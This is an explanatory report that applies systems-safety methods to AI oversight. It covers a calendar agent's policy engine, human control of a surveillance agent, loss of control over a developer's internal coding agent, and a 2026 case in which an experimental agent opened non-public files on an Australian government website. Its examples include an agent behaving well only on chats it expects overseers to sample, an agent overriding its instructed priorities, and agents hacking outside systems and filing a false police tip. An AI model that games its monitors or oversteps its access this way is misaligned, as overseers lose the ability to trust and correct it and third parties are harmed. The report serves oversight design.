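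The two specifications can conflict. A cautious developer could enforce SPEC1 by blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events, since private details might end up in what it writes. But the agent has to know about events to find a clash, and SPEC2 requires an email after it moves a meeting, so it would have no permitted way to finish the job. Doshi and colleagues suggest less drastic options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing only approved templates.

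They tested the idea in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analysis program searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found private data leaking into an outside email. With the policies, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people safely. The result shows that the rules are consistent and sufficient within a small model of the calendar, provided the labels are correct. They left building the policy engine and trying it with real tools for future work.

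The researchers limit the approach to agents with a narrow task because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. Practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues had the same doubt about applying STPA to general-purpose models.

### When people are the controllers

The policy engine depends on somebody having chosen the right rule. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how human oversight of an AI system could fail, including when the overseers' instructions are mistaken. It models people as the controllers and places the AI in the process they control. A table lists possible causes of failure for each part of this control loop and links them to characteristics of AI such as deception or rapid change. An analyst would use these as prompts in the last step of STPA, when looking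 for loss scenarios.

They try the prompts on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor the chats of terrorism suspects. The agent flags conversations in which people seem to be planning a bombing. Human overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with intelligence from other sources. The overseers can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, or take it out of service.

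| Part of the loop | Possible cause | In the chat-monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| How the overseers choose an action | They depend on the AI and are unwilling to restrict it | They keep using the agent despite its mistakes |
| The overseers' process model | They don't know that conditions have changed | Suspects adopt new code words and the agent misses them |
| The process containing the AI | The AI ranks its goals differently from what people intended | The agent puts privacy first and does not flag chats that would identify people |
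| The way commands reach the AI | A change takes too long | New search terms wait for approval while suspects use them |
| The way feedback reaches the overseers | The AI supplies misleading information | The agent behaves well only on the chats it expects the overseers to sample |

To address the last scenario, the agency could add a safeguard like the flight filter, but for feedback. A separate program could choose the samples at random and store the original messages, with the agent unable to read the sampling plan or alter the record. The overseers' information about the agent would then depend less on its cooperation.

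Another scenario shows how enforcing a rule can do harm. The agent discovers patterns that predict bomb plots better than the overseers' list of terms, and stops flagging some chats that contain those terms. The overseers notice and order it to go back to the list, which makes the agency more likely to miss a plot. Software that forced the agent to follow the list would have the same effect. Enforcement makes compliance more certain, so somebody also needs to be responsible for checking whether the rule is still a good one.

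Barrett and colleagues say the prompts were straightforward to apply, but they were applying their own framework to a case they had invented. They do not compare the framework with other methods or claim that the prompts are complete. The example lists a single loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. It omits harm to people whom the agent wrongly flags, even though the overseers are supposed to limit false alarms. Those people appear only in one row of a table, and no hazard or constraint covers them.

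The framework covers a system in operation, with one set of human controllers. It does not yet cover several agents working together, an AI that modifies itself, or systems with no single controller. It also leaves out the managers and regulators above the overseers. One cause that Barrett and colleagues describe is that nobody feels responsible for setting safety constraints, and an analyst would need to include those higher levels to decide who should.

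### Who owns a rule once software enforces it

Hobbs and colleagues identify a human who can take over from the filter, but the calendar rules have no comparable person. The steps that Doshi and colleagues adapt from STPA do not include drawing a control structure, and REQ2 assigns its task to the agent. Three organisations could be responsible for the rule: the company that developed the model, the provider of the calendar and email tools, and the firm that deploys the agent.

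The model developer is the least suitable party for this responsibility. It can make the model more likely to follow instructions, but the purpose of a separate policy engine is to avoid relying on that. The developer also doesn't know who is attending the firm's meetings. It can reasonably take on the smaller duty of warning the firm before a model version changes, so that staff can test the agent again.

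The tool provider knows what its tools do, so it is the natural party to supply the labels. If it marks private event details as public, the engine will release them even though it applies its rules correctly, just as a wrong position report could defeat the flight filter. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use tools only from trusted vendors or require the labels to be certified before connecting a tool, but they don't say who would certify them. The provider can be responsible for the accuracy of its labels, but it doesn't control which other tools a customer combines with its own.

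The deploying firm selects the tools, writes the specifications and decides which actions need the user's approval. Doshi and colleagues say these policies reflect the risks that developers are "prepared to accept". In the calendar example, the employee with the medical appointment and the colleagues who might miss a meeting would bear those risks. A manager with authority over the agent should therefore approve the rules, since a programmer writing a configuration file may not realise that the choice affects other people.

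The firm can return part of the decision to the user by asking for confirmation, but this works only if the request shows the user what is at stake. In the calendar example, the user would have needed to see the email. People who are asked often also start approving requests without reading them, so each request the firm adds makes the others less effective.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports how the developers of a tool that uses language models for hazard analysis applied STPA to the tool itself. They derived 29 principles for the tool and the software around it, and tied them to specific points in the code. An auditor could use such a record to find the program that applies a principle, but would still need to know who may change that program and who must respond when it fails. The analysis does include one human role, an on-call engineer, among the controllers.

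SPEC2, the rule about notifying attendees, does well on some of the five tests. It requires a specific action, one email to each attendee after every update, and is easy to check because a program can compare the log of updates with the log of emails. Few of the duties in the earlier cases left records this complete. However, an email giving the wrong time would satisfy the rule as written, so the check should also compare the time in the email with the calendar.

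The condition is clear, but the deadline is weaker. REQ2 uses the word "promptly", which SPEC2 replaces with a required order of tool calls. Neither sets a number of minutes after which somebody must step in if the agent stops working just after it moves a meeting. The means are also incomplete. The engine can refuse an action by intercepting tool calls, but that does not send a missing email. The firm would need software that sends a standard notification itself or reverses the update.

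SPEC2 has no owner at all. To supply one, the firm could give its head of office systems the following duty, written here as an illustration:

- ensure that every attendee receives the correct new time within five minutes of a change;
- suspend the agent's ability to move meetings if notifications fail, and have staff contact the attendees;
- arrange for an engineer outside the team to test the rule whenever the model, a tool or the rule itself changes.

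The head of office systems would need the authority to suspend the agent even when other departments want to keep using it, and enough staff to contact attendees by hand while it is off.

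## An AI developer's internal coding agent

The firm in the calendar example could divide responsibility with the companies that supplied its model and tools. An AI developer that uses its own model to write its software has no such suppliers. It trains the model, builds the tools and sets the rules, so nearly everyone who could be given a safety duty works for it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used what AI developers publish to work out who those people are.

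Their paper, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, is about a coding agent at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Engineers give the agent tasks, it writes and runs code, and its changes go into the company's shared codebase. It may also be able to change the software that trains and tests models, where a bad change could make it harder for the company to notice later ones.

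Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to do so. By Carlucci and colleagues' definition, a company with a working shutdown command can still have lost control if it always issues the command too late to prevent serious harm.

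*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) earlier applied STPA to an internal agent that might leak secret code. Carlucci and colleagues keep such a leak on their list of losses and add the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase, which they consider the most distinctive risk of using agents internally.

### Checking a plan for missing people

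The study applies three methods. The first, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), comes from Fleming's 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes who will run a system, what authority they will have and what information they will receive. Engineers usually write one before they design the system. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody has adequate responsibility for safety, and whether the controllers coordinate.

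AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer. They compiled it from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and Californian and European law. They turned its statements into rows of a table, each listing a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and the feedback to the controller.

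According to the concept of operations, the company has some capability to pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model if confidence in it drops sufficiently. It could fall back on a weaker but trusted model, or on people. This gives an action and a rough condition for taking it. But a diagram of the company needs a more specific controller than "the company", and the sources don't specify who decides or how that person would learn that confidence had dropped. The row for this action therefore has "absent" under both controller and feedback.

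The analysts make two passes. In the first, they use only the official documents and the law, and label each element as explicitly stated, implied, or absent, without guessing at what is missing. They make an exception for practices so common in the industry that nobody would assume they were absent just because the documents do not mention them. For these, the analysts ask who governs the practice instead of whether it exists.

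They use the completed rows to derive requirements that the plan must meet to make sense. In the second pass, they compare these requirements with other evidence, such as research on how the companies operate, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and mark each one as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" becomes a request for disclosure. The main findings come from the first pass. The paper does not list the verdicts from the second, so readers can't tell how many of the gaps the other evidence might fill.

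### Four actions and nobody to take them

The first pass produced a model with 15 controllers and 21 rows, and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents covered monitoring and enforcement in fairly good detail, and most of the gaps there concern whether a safeguard is fast or large enough, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The documents covered who sets policy and who coordinates the safeguards in much less detail.

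The table below shows one row with a named controller, T-11, and the four without.

| Row | Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-11 | Human code reviewer | Review code changes before they enter the shared codebase, and approve or reject them | The change, an AI reviewer's assessment and the results of security tests |
| T-02 | Absent | Own and maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access, including any later expansion | Absent |
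| T-03 | Absent | Assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and produce the quarterly summaries that California requires | Absent |
| T-21 | Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use of the model if confidence in it drops sufficiently | Absent |
| T-22 | Absent | Report safety incidents to the regulator | The incident itself |

Row T-11 assigns a decision to a role and supplies the information needed to make it. A company could add names and a rota and would then have most of what it needs to make specific people responsible for that decision. Row T-02 has no comparable assignment. If the agent gains access to one more system each month, each addition may seem reasonable to whoever approves it, but nobody is responsible for reviewing the agent's total access.

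Carlucci and colleagues found the same problem with other enforcement mechanisms. The documents describe access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without approval, tests that flag changes to security-relevant code, and sandboxes (restricted environments in which the agent runs). But they do not identify who writes the policy that each mechanism enforces. Code reviewers examine individual changes later in the process, so they are unlikely to notice that the rules as a whole have loosened. The calendar example also did not specify who writes the policy for its policy engine.

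A row with a controller may still lack an owner, because nine of the 15 controllers are AI models or other software. Of the 21 rows, software carries out nine, people carry out eight, and nobody carries out the other four. The sandbox that limits what the agent can do needs a person who is accountable for it, as does the autobrake in the aircraft example.

The remaining pattern is an imbalance of authority. An executive-level safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete (T-20), but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart who can narrow a model's use once it has begun. However, their table shows that the same officer has at least some power to restrict use, because the officer makes scaling decisions, which include authorising or restricting the scope of deployment (T-19). The narrower claim still holds that nobody has a clearly assigned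 duty to pull back a model already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that companies lack the people missing from the analysis. A company may have an owner for its access policy and see no reason to publish that person's job title. The generic developer is also a composite. For example, its 30-minute delay before human review comes from OpenAI, while other details of its monitoring come from Anthropic. It can therefore have a gap that no real company has, if one company's document describes an action and another's identifies who performs it. The results are best treated as questions to ask each company.

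### What California requires

Two of the four actions matter more to an outsider because they are legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the framework must cover risk from the internal use of models, and developers must also produce quarterly summaries of that risk. The law also requires developers to report safety incidents within set deadlines and protects employees who raise concerns.

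When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers could face financial penalties over the commitments in their frameworks. It also described the summaries as confidential disclosures to the state, so outsiders should not expect to read them. But a company could publish the job title of the person who produces the summaries without revealing their contents.

The risks that the law covers also reach beyond the study's control structure. For its compliance with SB 53, OpenAI counts as severe harm a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, all from the company's point of view:

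- intellectual property;
- adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies;
- reputation;
- revenue or shareholder value;
- legal standing;
- human control over infrastructure or the codebase.

None of the losses is an injury to a person. The researchers treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder and limit their analysis to the company, because analysing both levels would be too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

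This keeps the work manageable, but whoever took on T-03 would have to assess harms that the diagram leaves out. The 15 controllers don't include the regulator either. In row T-22 a report goes out, but the model includes no official who reads it, asks a question or orders a change. The CAST analysis of the Tempe crash did include local, state and federal government.

### A stop command that comes too late

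STECA shows which controllers the documents omit. For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues instead assume a working set of controllers and ask how those controllers could still go wrong. They simplify the company to three controllers: the software engineer who uses the agent, a group called Safety and Security Oversight, and the agent itself. The controlled process is the codebase. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut down the running copy ("kill instance" in the study). The oversight group can also shut down that copy, or replace the agent's output with a trusted model's. The agent writes code and runs commands.

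The researchers identify eight hazards and illustrate the method with H-4, in which the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. This could happen if a company gave its engineers a more capable model but kept the monitoring designed for the old one. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint SC-4a, which requires the safeguards to match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. If they do not, SC-4b requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the safeguards can handle.

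The next step is to look for unsafe control actions. In UCA-4.3a, the oversight group gives the kill command too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. This is the third type in Leveson and Thomas's list, a suitable action at the wrong time. The study links it to hazard H-4, but H-6 is a more direct match because it covers the agent working faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

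Two of the scenarios behind UCA-4.3a involve delay, but they need different remedies. In one, the overseers correctly see that they must stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure holds them up. For example, an analyst on duty might have to get approval from two managers. The executive who writes the decision rules could fix this by letting the analyst act alone. In the other, a warning is issued but sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches anyone. Giving the analyst more authority would not fix that problem, which is the responsibility of the team that runs the monitoring.

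The companies' own descriptions make late intervention plausible. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their agents offline, with reviews after a session ends. One of the documents gives a time for human review, about 30 minutes after the interaction. By then the session has finished, so a kill command can't stop it, and the useful action is to undo the agent's work before other software or people build on it. The generic developer has some faster safeguards, including a classifier that can block individual actions when the agent works with high autonomy.

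In another scenario from the study's appendix, a controller may not act because it assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The engineer and the oversight group can both shut down the agent, and each could reasonably expect the other to do it, since the engineer is closer to the work and the oversight group has the monitoring results. Dutch officials described the same kind of mutual reliance.

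The published STPA doesn't settle who should go first. It has no list of responsibilities like R-1 to R-8 in the aircraft example, and moves straight from constraints to unsafe control actions and scenarios. SC-4b and the similar constraints for other hazards assign their tasks to "the system", so the company has to decide who must detect the mismatch and who must restrict the model.

The scenarios also need checking by people who know a real company. A language model generated about 250 of them, the researchers verified them, and another instance of the model sorted them into broader groups. The researchers warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they call the scenarios candidates. They do not rank them because they have no data on how often such delays occur. They acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn a different control structure from the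 same documents and found different hazards.

The third method Carlucci and colleagues use is Erik Hollnagel's FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). It traces how small variations in connected activities can reinforce one another, so that ordinary work weakens safeguards without any control failing. For example, permission exceptions might accumulate while reviewers face more code and analysts drop alarms that rarely prove useful, weakening several safeguards at once. An owner for T-02 could notice part of this drift. FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents.

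### Looking for the owners in current frameworks

Companies have revised or added to their safety documents, so some of the missing owners might now be public. The study's references also omit two relevant documents. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published its own framework for SB 53 and European rules on 28 May 2026, shortly before the study appeared. These documents are the first places to look for who produces the summaries for California or reports an incident, so omitting them weakens the finding more for those two duties than for access policy or the power to pause.

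Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, specifies who is responsible for risk assessment. Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The reports cover some models used only internally, including any deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

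The policy's change log doesn't list this approval step among the changes made after February 2026, so the step was probably already in the version that Carlucci and colleagues used. They may have marked T-03 as absent because the row combines two tasks, assessing the risk and producing the summaries for the state. Anthropic's policy assigns the risk assessment but doesn't mention the summaries. It leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to other documents, so another document may assign the summaries.

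According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the legal entity OpenAI OpCo LLC holds OpenAI's duties under California law. It resembles an owner in one way that a box on a diagram does not, because a regulator can pursue it. But a person still has to write the summary, and the company needs to know whom to ask if the summary is late.

OpenAI's framework contains more on incidents. The company maintains a response plan for assessing an event, determining its severity and notifying the right internal teams. Response teams then investigate and contain the problem. The section on incidents uses only "we" for whoever must then report to the authorities within the deadline. A duty written this way can look complete from outside while several departments each believe that another will send the report.

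Access policy is the action with the least clear owner. Anthropic's policy does not assign anyone to decide which internal systems a model may reach or to review how that access grows. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the implementation of the whole policy, including its resources, but an engineer could not tell from such a general duty who can refuse a new permission. A company's chief information security officer would be a natural choice. Blockport reports that OpenAI's chief information security officer can propose changes to the company's framework, but that is a different job from reviewing an agent's permissions every month.

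The power to stop a model is harder to classify because companies mostly describe it as an approval decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes the approver as a "designated internal governance body". Since September 2025, the safety case requirement has also applied to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

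That body may be well known inside Google, but an outsider can't tell from its description which person or team to approach. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added a governance section. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists 3.1 as the latest version.

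Revisions since the study have done little to fill these gaps. Anthropic's July update changed the threshold for automated research, the dates and redactions of Risk Reports, who inside the company receives them in full, and how outside reviewers can divide the work. None of these changes makes anyone responsible for any of the four actions. OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August.

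### The power to pause, put to the tests

People who can approve a model before deployment do not necessarily have a way to withdraw it afterwards. By then, engineers may depend on it for their daily work, and stopping it would visibly disrupt that work. The table applies the five tests to the pause authority at the study's generic developer and to the nearest equivalent in Anthropic's policy.

| Test | Generic developer (T-21) | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
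|---|---|---|
| Owner | None named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Action | Pause, restrict or reroute use of the model | Delay development and deployment |
| Condition or deadline | Confidence "drops sufficiently"; no time limit | Two situations that depend on competitors; no time limit |
| Means | A fallback model or human-led process, but no specified feedback | Authority over plans, with regular Risk Reports |
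| Check | None specified | Notice to the board, later Risk Reports and an outside review of procedure about once a year |

The generic developer fully passes only the test of action and partly passes the test of means. Anthropic does better, especially on the test of the owner. Two identifiable people make the decision and must promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic must also brief regularly on its risk work. However, the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two people disagree. A company that wanted to make stopping easier than continuing could let either person pause a model and require both to restart it.

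Anthropic's commitment to pause has weakened. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate much of AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

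Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer that stops alone may leave less careful developers in the lead and so make the world less safe. Because this argument is about competition between companies, it is a weaker objection to a short pause in the internal use of one model, which would take up some engineering time but not necessarily lose the company its lead. The policy also makes the owners' duty depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

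Commitments of this kind are widespread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements it analyses. Somebody still has to recognise when a condition has been met, and events in August 2026 showed that this can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after recent tests of a coming model called Astra, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

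Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. A frontier developer can therefore stop important work, at least for a time. But deciding to postpone a training run can take days, so the pause is weak evidence that someone on a night shift could halt an agent that was damaging the codebase.

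T-21 concerns pausing a model's use across the company, which falls between killing one copy of an agent, which may take minutes, and delaying a new generation of models, which may last months. Different people may hold the information and the authority needed to pause a model. Reports that arrive every three to six months can inform a decision about the next model, but they are too infrequent to alert the Responsible Scaling Officer to something that went wrong this morning. In the generic developer, the analysts who see the alerts can only escalate them, and the responses listed for the incident team include reversing the damage and improving the monitoring but not pausing the model. The list may be incomplete, but the oversight group's ability to shut an agent down is only an assumption in the STPA.

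A company could close this gap by giving its head of safety oversight a separate duty. For example, the head would have to remove the model's ability to change shared code within ten minutes of a human reviewer confirming a serious alert, whether or not the chief executive can be reached. A deputy on call would have the same power at night. The model would regain access only after the Responsible Scaling Officer approves it in writing. Every quarter, someone outside the department would run an unannounced drill and report to the board how long the pause took.

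The ten minutes begin only when a reviewer confirms the alert, so the head of monitoring would need a deadline too. Both managers would also need protection when they stop a model that later proves harmless. The study's scenarios include a controller who knows the safe action but would suffer personally for taking it, and a false alarm that makes colleagues less willing to obey the next order. If a manager's bonus depends on how much code the agent produces, the manager may not use the written authority to pause it.

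Making the agent wait would solve part of the problem. One of the study's constraints, SC-6b, allows the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. If no change could enter the shared codebase before the monitoring result arrived, a slow alert would delay the code instead of arriving after the damage. Like Leveson's high-power outlet, this safeguard would not depend on anyone reacting in time. But the delay would affect engineers every day, and someone would have to be responsible for the rule when they asked for an exception.

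## OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government in 2026

An agent running inside an AI company can also access systems that belong to other people, who may then depend on the company to tell them what happened. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the agency about it in September.

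The direct harm appears to have been small. The website publishes aggregate statistics for researchers, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Most criticism since then has been about how long OpenAI took to report it.

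### From the breach to the announcement

OpenAI was testing a model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. The model also retrieved internal files.

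OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. It began reviewing its earlier tests only after July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI security engineer told a conference that staff did not realise their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI then investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report. Its wider review uncovered the Medicare breach and activity on three other Australian government websites.

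On 23 November the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, reconstructs the events from them. The dates below are in Australian time; in California time, the breach happened on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
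|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
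| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |

Of the 83 days before the email, at least 29 passed after OpenAI's own staff had recorded the incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened that period, but not the weeks before it, which depended on how closely OpenAI watched its agents.

Other developers have also been slow to discover what their models did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

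### Why the notice came late

An analyst can use CAST to examine the notice alone, asking what each controller did and why it seemed reasonable. The analysis here is an illustration based on public facts. A full CAST analysis would require interviews with the people involved.

Three of the controllers are OpenAI's executives, its security team and Services Australia. The security team investigated the breach and sent the email, and Services Australia could take the website offline. The fourth controller would be a regulator that could demand a notice, but Australia had no AI safety regulator with that power.

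The control action is OpenAI's internal decision to notify the affected party, which somebody could make too late. The email itself was feedback to Services Australia, because OpenAI has no authority over the agency. The hazard is that an outside system stays vulnerable to a known form of intrusion while its operator is unaware of it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the response "was not good enough" and that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a company spokesperson had also attributed the delay to checking the facts.

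This reason for waiting had some merit. OpenAI was searching through billions of test and training runs, and an unfounded warning could have wasted an agency's time. Kwon also said the situation was new. But he told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information.

The agency's response supports that lesson. Although OpenAI had spent a month checking, Services Australia still had to verify the report for itself, and did so within about four days of reading the email, including a weekend.

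The extra time did not settle every important fact either. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement ten days later included credentials among the things the model retrieved. The two statements may refer to different kinds of credential, and it is unclear when OpenAI noticed the discrepancy or whether it had already corrected the agency. The discrepancy matters because an agency has less reason to replace its credentials if it believes none were taken.

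It is also unclear who at OpenAI decided to wait, and when the executives learned of the breach. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Whether Altman knew by then is not public. If he did, the executives missed an opportunity to tell the government directly, and the remedy is a rule for executives. If he did not, the security team's findings had gone about three weeks without reaching him, and the remedy is faster internal reporting.

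The email went to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff checked this inbox once a day, although the agency also had a security operations centre that worked around the clock. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI might have avoided the delay by telephoning, and the agency might have avoided it by forwarding messages from the inbox straight to the operations centre.

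Once staff had read the email, they treated it as a report of a software vulnerability. They checked it, rated the impact as low and worked on the repair. This made sense for protecting one website, but it meant other parts of government were told later. The AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for assessing AI models, learned of the breach on 19 September. That afternoon an adviser to the minister had asked whether the agency had involved it, and the agency's security chief replied that the agency had concentrated on the cyber incident. The National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach the same day. OpenAI's agents had been active on other government websites too, so officials who could warn other departments needed to know sooner.

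The most serious gap in feedback came earlier. Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia did not raise the alarm itself, so it relied on OpenAI to warn it. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. It is unclear whether the agency's logs had captured the agent's activity in June and nobody examined them, or whether there was little to see.

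### What the existing rules required

The briefing of 18 September told the minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. That was probably right about the late notice, because OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they reported such incidents at their own discretion, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

Several reporting rules existed in 2026. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which mainly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Developers may sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme deals with personal information.

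| Rule | Deadline | Who must be told | Did it cover this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police | Probably not, as no such harm or risk is known |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful, as the breach was outside the EU and its known impact was low |
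| Australian data breach scheme | 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then notice as soon as practicable | The privacy regulator and the people affected | No, unless personal information was exposed; the duty would then fall on the agency |

Even if the EU code and SB 53 had applied, neither would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the agency that could repair the vulnerability. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 17 August to report under the EU code's five-day limit and until 27 August under SB 53's 15-day limit. Unless somebody passed the news on, officials in Brussels or Sacramento could have known about the vulnerability while Services Australia did not.

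The Australian scheme starts with the organisation that holds the data. That works when a hospital or bank discovers its own breach, but here the company whose model caused the breach knew about it first. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the federal auditor had already found a similar gap, in that Services Australia could not compel other organisations to tell it about breaches involving Medicare numbers or its other identifiers. The auditor recommended that the government consider arrangements for timely notice.

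The same audit suggests that a deadline alone is not enough. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It made 117 of those reports at least 50 days after it became aware of the breach, which is longer than the month OpenAI took to notify the government. An internal audit in 2023 had found that staff were not completing their assessments within the required 30 days.

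### What has changed since

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the access and its handling of the response. It promised a local response task force and money to improve Australia's cyber defences. At the October hearing, Kwon added that OpenAI should use the right channels and make sure several parts of a government know what is happening.

By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The review does more to speed up the discovery of past incidents than to speed up future notices.

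In September, one of Gallagher's staff found press reports that OpenAI aimed to disclose incidents within six business days when they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 when they needed a minor investigation. These targets concern publication, but an affected organisation may need a private warning first so that it can repair its system before the incident becomes public. The phrase "ready for disclosure" also leaves OpenAI to decide when the six days begin.

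The government commissioned a rapid review by its own departments. The *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), asked the review to examine reporting thresholds, escalation routes and AI companies' duties to notify. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it has not released the full report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons.

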